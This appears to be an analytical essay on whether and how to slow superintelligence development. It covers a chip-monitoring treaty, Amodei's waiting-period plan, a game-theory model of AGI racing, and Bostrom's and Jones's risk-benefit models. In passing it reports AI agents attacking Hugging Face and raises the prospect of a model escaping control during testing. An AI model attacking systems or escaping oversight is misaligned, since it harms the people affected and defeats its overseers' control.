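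To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. If a country openly broke the treaty, the others could use sanctions and then stronger measures.

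The treaty would also ban some research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so a limit on chips alone would soon be too weak. A single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), contributed about two years' worth of this progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. This would be a serious intrusion into science, and Scher and colleagues say they are not happy to propose it.

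They also admit that governments could misuse the surveillance, and that no country yet has the will to sign. The treaty has another weakness as of late 2026. They wrote that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic's figures on Claude suggest that a model may already be able to do that much. If so, researchers would have powerful help in getting around a treaty that left existing models in free use.

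### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's plan would slow companies down, but it would not require AI to remain a tool. The first step is to bring in outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, he says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The second step, coordination among companies in democracies, would need governments' help where the law makes coordination difficult. The third, coordination with authoritarian countries, would depend on whether those countries could prove they were complying. Meanwhile, he would keep the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

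His November essay turns this into an outline for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time.

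Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remained before AI escaped human control, a 14-day waiting period for each would add up to a delay of 84 days. On the same assumption, the longer waiting periods would give 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a big difference. The real delay could be shorter, because companies could spend the waiting periods building data centres or improving AI with their older models.

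The waiting period would hardly affect narrow research. It covers only work on better AI, so a biologist could still use a new model to design drugs during it, though over time scientists would get each new general model somewhat later. Evaluators could check compliance by looking at what a company's computers were running, but they would often have to judge whether a project counted as AI research.

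Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so official approval could make dangerous work look safe. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. He says the only federal bill the company has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

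Amodei and Aguirre also disagree about liability. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says companies should pay for harm when they have failed to take reasonable care. Under Aguirre's rule, a careful company would have to pay too. That would give it a much stronger reason not to build AGI, since no amount of care would protect it from the cost of an accident.

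### Why developers might race anyway

All of these plans ask developers to give up a possible lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to explain why fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop such a race.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. V is the value of the prize, and I is the cost of deployment. The AI turns out safe with probability π, and otherwise each player loses D. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize.

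payoff for deploying first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

payoff for coming second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a player would rather be first or second. The table shows an example where the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the AI has a 60% chance of being safe.

| What happens | Winner takes all, D = 200 | Winner takes all, D = 2,000 | Equal shares, D = 200 |
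| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A player deploys first | −30 | −750 | −60 |
| A player comes second | −80 | −800 | −50 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth 50 more than coming second, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes that lead players to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. In this example, it runs from about 17 to 150 when D is 200, and from about 17 to 1,350 when D is 2,000. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive if its rival doesn't attack either.

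Developers who worry about safety may have an even stronger reason to race. If a developer thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50% chance, deploying first is worth an extra 20 to that developer when D is 200, and an extra 200 when D is 2,000. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who have justified their work this way. If each developer believes it is the careful one, concern about the danger speeds up the race.

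But these results depend on each player expecting the other to deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −30, so a player who trusted its rival to wait would also wait. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that restraint can be stable when the cost of misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly argues that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests under some conditions. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and that developers are already racing.

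The disagreement is therefore largely about trust, so it matters a lot whether countries can monitor each other. Tan thinks monitoring would help while both sides were far from AGI, since each could see that it had time to be careful. But it could backfire when AGI was close, because a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

Tan proposes reducing this danger by sharing the prize. With equal shares, coming second is slightly better than deploying first in the example, because the second player doesn't pay for deployment. A large enough penalty would also work. If the first player had to pay an additional 125 when its AI turned out unsafe, the expected cost of 50 would cancel the advantage of being first. No company could pay enough to compensate for human extinction, so Tan wants developers to pay a deposit in advance and lose it if they deploy without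 an independent safety certificate.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. The Hugging Face incident was a small test of this prediction. Afterwards, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI, but so far Anthropic has delayed its next model by only about six weeks.

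## Weighing the benefits of superintelligence against the risk

Weighing cures against the risk of catastrophe requires measuring both in the same unit. Bostrom uses the remaining years of life of people now alive. This unit suits his comparison with heart surgery, because ageing and extinction both take years from people, but it leaves out future generations and, apart from a rough adjustment for quality of life, most other things people care about.

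### Launching now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and raise this to 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everybody at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching now raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If success brought only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for life after success being better, not just longer. If each of those 60 years were worth two of today's, the limit would rise to 67%.

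The 97% limit depends on rejuvenation, which may be impossible, but even a small chance of it can keep the limit high. If success has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and a 90% chance of bringing 60, the average is 194 years and the limit is still 79%. The average would be the same if the treatment certainly worked but reached only one person in ten. To get a much lower limit, a sceptic has to think rejuvenation very unlikely or deny that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40.

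One reader of Bostrom's forum edition pointed out a footnote that allows x to stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. The same calculation then favours killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and that it would be misleading to say it makes such a risk acceptable. His reading of the mathematics is fair, but his own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

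The model also counts only deaths as failures. If a superintelligence or a dictator permanently disempowered people but kept them alive for centuries, those centuries would raise life expectancy. Bostrom's quality weights could reflect how bad such a life was, but he requires them to be positive, so no life can count as worse than death.

### If tools lengthen life too

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years by assuming that medicine does not improve much without superintelligence. The illustrative table below, which is not from his paper, compares that assumption with a world in which tool AI raises remaining life expectancy to 55 years. Each percentage is the highest risk at which launching now would still raise life expectancy.

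| What successful superintelligence brings | Limit if people otherwise have 40 years | Limit if tools give them 55 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 years | 33% | 8% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 46% | 25% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | 72% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 96% |

Having tool AI greatly reduces the risk worth taking to build superintelligence if superintelligence would mostly deliver the same cures slightly sooner or better, but hardly reduces it if superintelligence would end ageing and tools never could. People who agree about what AlphaFold and its successors will do for medicine can therefore still disagree completely about how much risk to take.

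### Waiting for AI to become safer

The choice is not really between now and never. Developers could wait while researchers make AI safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that a constant share of people, 1/40, die each year before launch and 1/1,400 after it, and that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. A rearrangement of his formula gives the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

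launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and r is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and launch should wait until the risk falls to 19%. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, but only eight months if it starts at 20%. In the second case, waiting a full year would cut the risk by two percentage points, but about as many people would die during the delay as the lower risk would save.

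Slow safety research makes the model more willing to gamble. At 1% a year, it recommends launching once the risk is below 69%, since people would die of old age long before the risk became small. At 50% a year, it waits for about 3%. (The published table of waiting times contains a mistake at the slow end. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, as a forum reader found.)

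Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. He discounts later years, so they count for less. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life that is 23 years away counts half as much as one now, so a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years is equivalent to 33 years, and one of 40 years to 18. He also assumes that life after success is twice as good. Finally, he adds risk aversion, which makes doubling someone's years only about 1.7 times as valuable. The first column of figures below comes from applying his formulas to a choice between now and never, and the waiting times are from his tables.

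| How the model values years of life | Highest risk for launching now rather than never | Best wait from 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait from 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
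| With both of these and risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting more than halves the limit in the first column. It also lengthens the waits, but from either starting point it lowers the risk at launch only from about 19% to 15%, because someone who can wait cares mainly about how fast the risk is falling compared with how fast people are dying. Even the cautious settings in the last row lead to a launch at a risk of about 18% to 21%, which most people would consider extremely high.

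### Build AGI quickly, then pause

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety researchers will learn much more once they have an AGI to study and can use its abilities in their own work, so a year of waiting at that point should reduce the risk more than a year of waiting now.

In a typical version of his model, the risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available and by another 25% over the following year. It then falls by 5% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the period of fast progress. If AGI would normally take another ten years to build, the best course in the model is to get it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. At a starting risk of 50%, the risk at launch would still be about 26%.

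He also adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The tests improve the expected result in every version he tries, sometimes by delaying the launch and sometimes by bringing it forward. In one version, the average wait after AGI rises from 1.3 years to 3.2 and the risk falls from 20% to 17%. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 because developers no longer have to delay systems that keep passing. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act when a system fails one.

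The burst of safety progress is an assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it. Amodei makes a related point when he says that researchers learn far more about the dangers from present models than they did from those of 2023. But Bostrom's model puts all the danger at the moment of launch, so it treats an AGI as harmless while its developers are still studying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of a model OpenAI had not released. If a much more capable model escaped during testing, the pause would come too late.

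There may also be no time for a pause. A company that is ahead could use its lead to take extra precautions, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement authority. But he estimates that present leads are a few months, well short of 1.3 years. A longer pause would require rivals to agree, and rushing to AGI could leave them less time to do so.

### A ten-year wait, with and without better medicine

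Suppose, again only as an illustration, that launching superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of extinction today but only a 5% risk in ten years. At the death rate Bostrom uses, 1/40 a year, a person alive today would have a 78% chance of surviving the ten years and a 74% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Launching now would give that person a better chance, 80%.

If tools cut the death rate to 1/60, about 85% of people would survive the wait. 80.4% would survive both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence, so waiting would save slightly more people. Better medicine reduces deaths during the wait even if it comes nowhere near ending ageing.

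However, Bostrom's death rate is too high for a decision about the next ten years. He chose 1/40 because it gives the right average lifespan, but a constant rate spreads deaths evenly over all ages, while real deaths are concentrated among the old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people, which is less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. At the real rate, about 92.5% of people would survive the ten years and 88% would survive both the wait and the launch. Waiting is then clearly better, even without any help from tools. If all years count equally, the same correction lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

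This suggests that a delay is worthwhile, even for people who care only about those now alive, if it prevents more expected deaths than it causes. Each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 83 million expected deaths among people now alive. A year's delay would cause at most 62 million, and fewer if superintelligence might fail or be unable to stop ageing. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 points.

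By Häggström's count, Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods might add up to 84 days. At most 14 million lives would be lost to that delay, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.17 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To be worthwhile, that delay would need to cut it by 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points, a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near 10%. A 30-year halt is much harder to justify this way. Roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die during it, so even if it eliminated the risk, the present risk would have to be above 25% for the halt to be worthwhile.

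Bostrom says that a medical breakthrough, especially an effective treatment for ageing, could push back the best launch date for superintelligence "considerably", and that specialised AI might produce it. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years. Waiting could make sense as soon as people could see the breakthrough coming, even before it happened.

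His tables show a smaller effect when he discounts later years. At a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate fell to 1/1,400 just as AGI became available. At a 1.5% discount rate, it would be 14.9 years.

A forum reader complained that Bostrom makes many detailed estimates but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late, when the tools are better. He does not expect the death rate to fall quickly, because new treatments need long trials. He thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI would more likely be for the worse, for example because of new bioweapons, and that would favour a shorter pause.

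### Extra wealth and the value of life

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society can use an AI that makes the economy grow by a rate g each year but has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. It can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. The best time to stop is when:

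u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is how good a year of life is at that level of consumption, and u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and it starts at about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, so society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

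How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and therefore how averse people are to risk. When γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. When it is 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how good a year can be, however rich people become. Solving the equation for three values gives very different results:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
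| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

A modest change in an assumption about preferences cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 25. Nobody can measure γ for incomes 55 times higher than today's, but the lower risks seem closer to what most people would accept, because someone who already lives comfortably has much more to lose than to gain.

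If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that even people with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%. They gain little from more goods but a lot from more years to enjoy what they have, and it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. In his model, as in Bostrom's, the case for a large gamble depends on longer life, so it weakens if tools can provide much of that gain.

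Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at the values US policymakers place on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk were spread over 20 years, it could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, provided the spending worked. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. That would be more than $310 billion a year in the United States, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), and in some cases the best figure is above 20% of GDP. A person who cares only about people now alive may therefore have reason to accept a large risk, but also has reason to spend far more on reducing it than anyone now does.

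### Counting future generations

The arguments so far count only existing people, but Bostrom became known for counting future people too. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if future lives count as much as present ones, safety matters enormously more than speed. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so humanity could have a vast number of descendants. If that future lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. On this impersonal view, even a tiny reduction in risk easily justifies a delay of a century.

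The argument does not support waiting forever, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way in the meantime. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, waiting would be worthwhile only while each year of delay cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is still far lower than the 0.75 points needed when only existing people count.

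Many people reject the impersonal view because it makes the eight billion people now alive almost irrelevant. One forum reader said it turns them into a rounding error. Others find the person-affecting view at least as hard to accept. It implies that if everyone now alive could live out a happy life, it would not matter if they were the last people ever. Earlier generations who reasoned this way might have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of living forever, and if they had lost, nobody would be here now.

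Bostrom said that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, so its consequences are worth working out separately. Those consequences change a great deal if people care even slightly about the future. A reader reran his model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008.

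A mixed view seems closer to what people want than either extreme. Most people care about their children and would hate the world to end, but would not give up their own lives for people who might live in a million years. This view favours waiting years, perhaps decades, for superintelligence, but not millions of years.

### Can people reverse a delay?

Aguirre's main argument for waiting is that people can end a delay but cannot undo extinction. A delay gives them time to learn whether launching superintelligence is the better choice, which has some value even if they eventually launch it.

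Humanity could later reverse a decision to delay superintelligence, but that wouldn't help people who die in the meantime, such as those with a terminal disease. If superintelligence could have stopped ageing, a ten-year delay would mean more than 600 million deaths that it could have prevented. Aguirre is right that most people would still be alive to enjoy the benefits, but those who wouldn't be are disproportionately old and ill, and they have the most to gain. Their deaths should count against delay, though they would be a much smaller loss than the death of everyone.

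Bostrom adds that a delay might become permanent. Whoever makes the decision could always prefer to wait a little longer, especially if leaders tend to be neither very old nor very ill. A temporary ban could also become permanent if people came to regard the idea of superintelligence with disgust. He also worries that a pause might push the work to less careful countries, require oppressive surveillance, or let cheap chips and better methods accumulate, so that progress would be dangerously fast when it resumed.

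Several of these objections apply to badly designed pauses more than to pausing itself. A treaty that also restricts chips and research, for example, would greatly reduce the build-up of both. But the objections show that a short pause with clear conditions for ending it is easier to defend than a ban with no end date. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two such conditions, scientific consensus and public support, though a determined minority of scientists could probably prevent a consensus for a very long time.

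### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

An average hides large differences between people. Imagine a choice between building superintelligence now, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and building it in ten years, with a 5% risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country will almost certainly live through the ten years, so waiting raises their chance of survival from 80% to 94%. For an 80-year-old with a 40% chance of reaching 90, waiting lowers it from 80% to 38%. If both thought only of themselves, the 20-year-old would be right to prefer waiting and the 80-year-old to prefer going ahead now.

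Bostrom thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But if a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years, the young have the stronger claim and waiting looks better. Bostrom rejects that premise, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

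Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that none of this is based on asking people what they want. He has long admired Bostrom but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He says it reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, when many also care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks Bostrom cannot escape responsibility by calling the analysis partial, since Bostrom chose to publish this part and leave the impersonal part for later.

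Häggström's strongest point is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent for an operation that endangers only the patient, while launching superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who refused. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He says the paper never mentions consent and calls this "shockingly elitist".

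Bostrom had answered a similar criticism from his forum readers. He said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and that his paper leaves open who should decide about AI. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideal. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's objection to acting on it, because a rise in average life expectancy does not entitle a company to risk people's lives without asking them.

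Polls suggest that companies do not have that permission, at least in the United States. In FLI's 2025 poll, most Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and neither question involved weighing a particular risk of extinction against a much longer life.

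Answers to such a question might depend heavily on its wording. One forum reader cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Many more did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. A fair vote on superintelligence would therefore require telling people what they might lose as well as what they might gain, and experts disagree about both.

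Refusing to launch would also impose a decision on people who had not agreed to it. A forum reader compared a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The reader was replying to someone who had pointed out that we can sue a factory whose pollution gives us cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure. Most legal and moral traditions similarly distinguish killing people from failing to save them, which puts a heavier burden of proof on those who want to launch. A dying patient can choose an experimental drug without making anyone else take it, but nobody can make that choice alone about superintelligence. Whatever a majority decided, the lives of the people who had voted against it would also depend on the decision.
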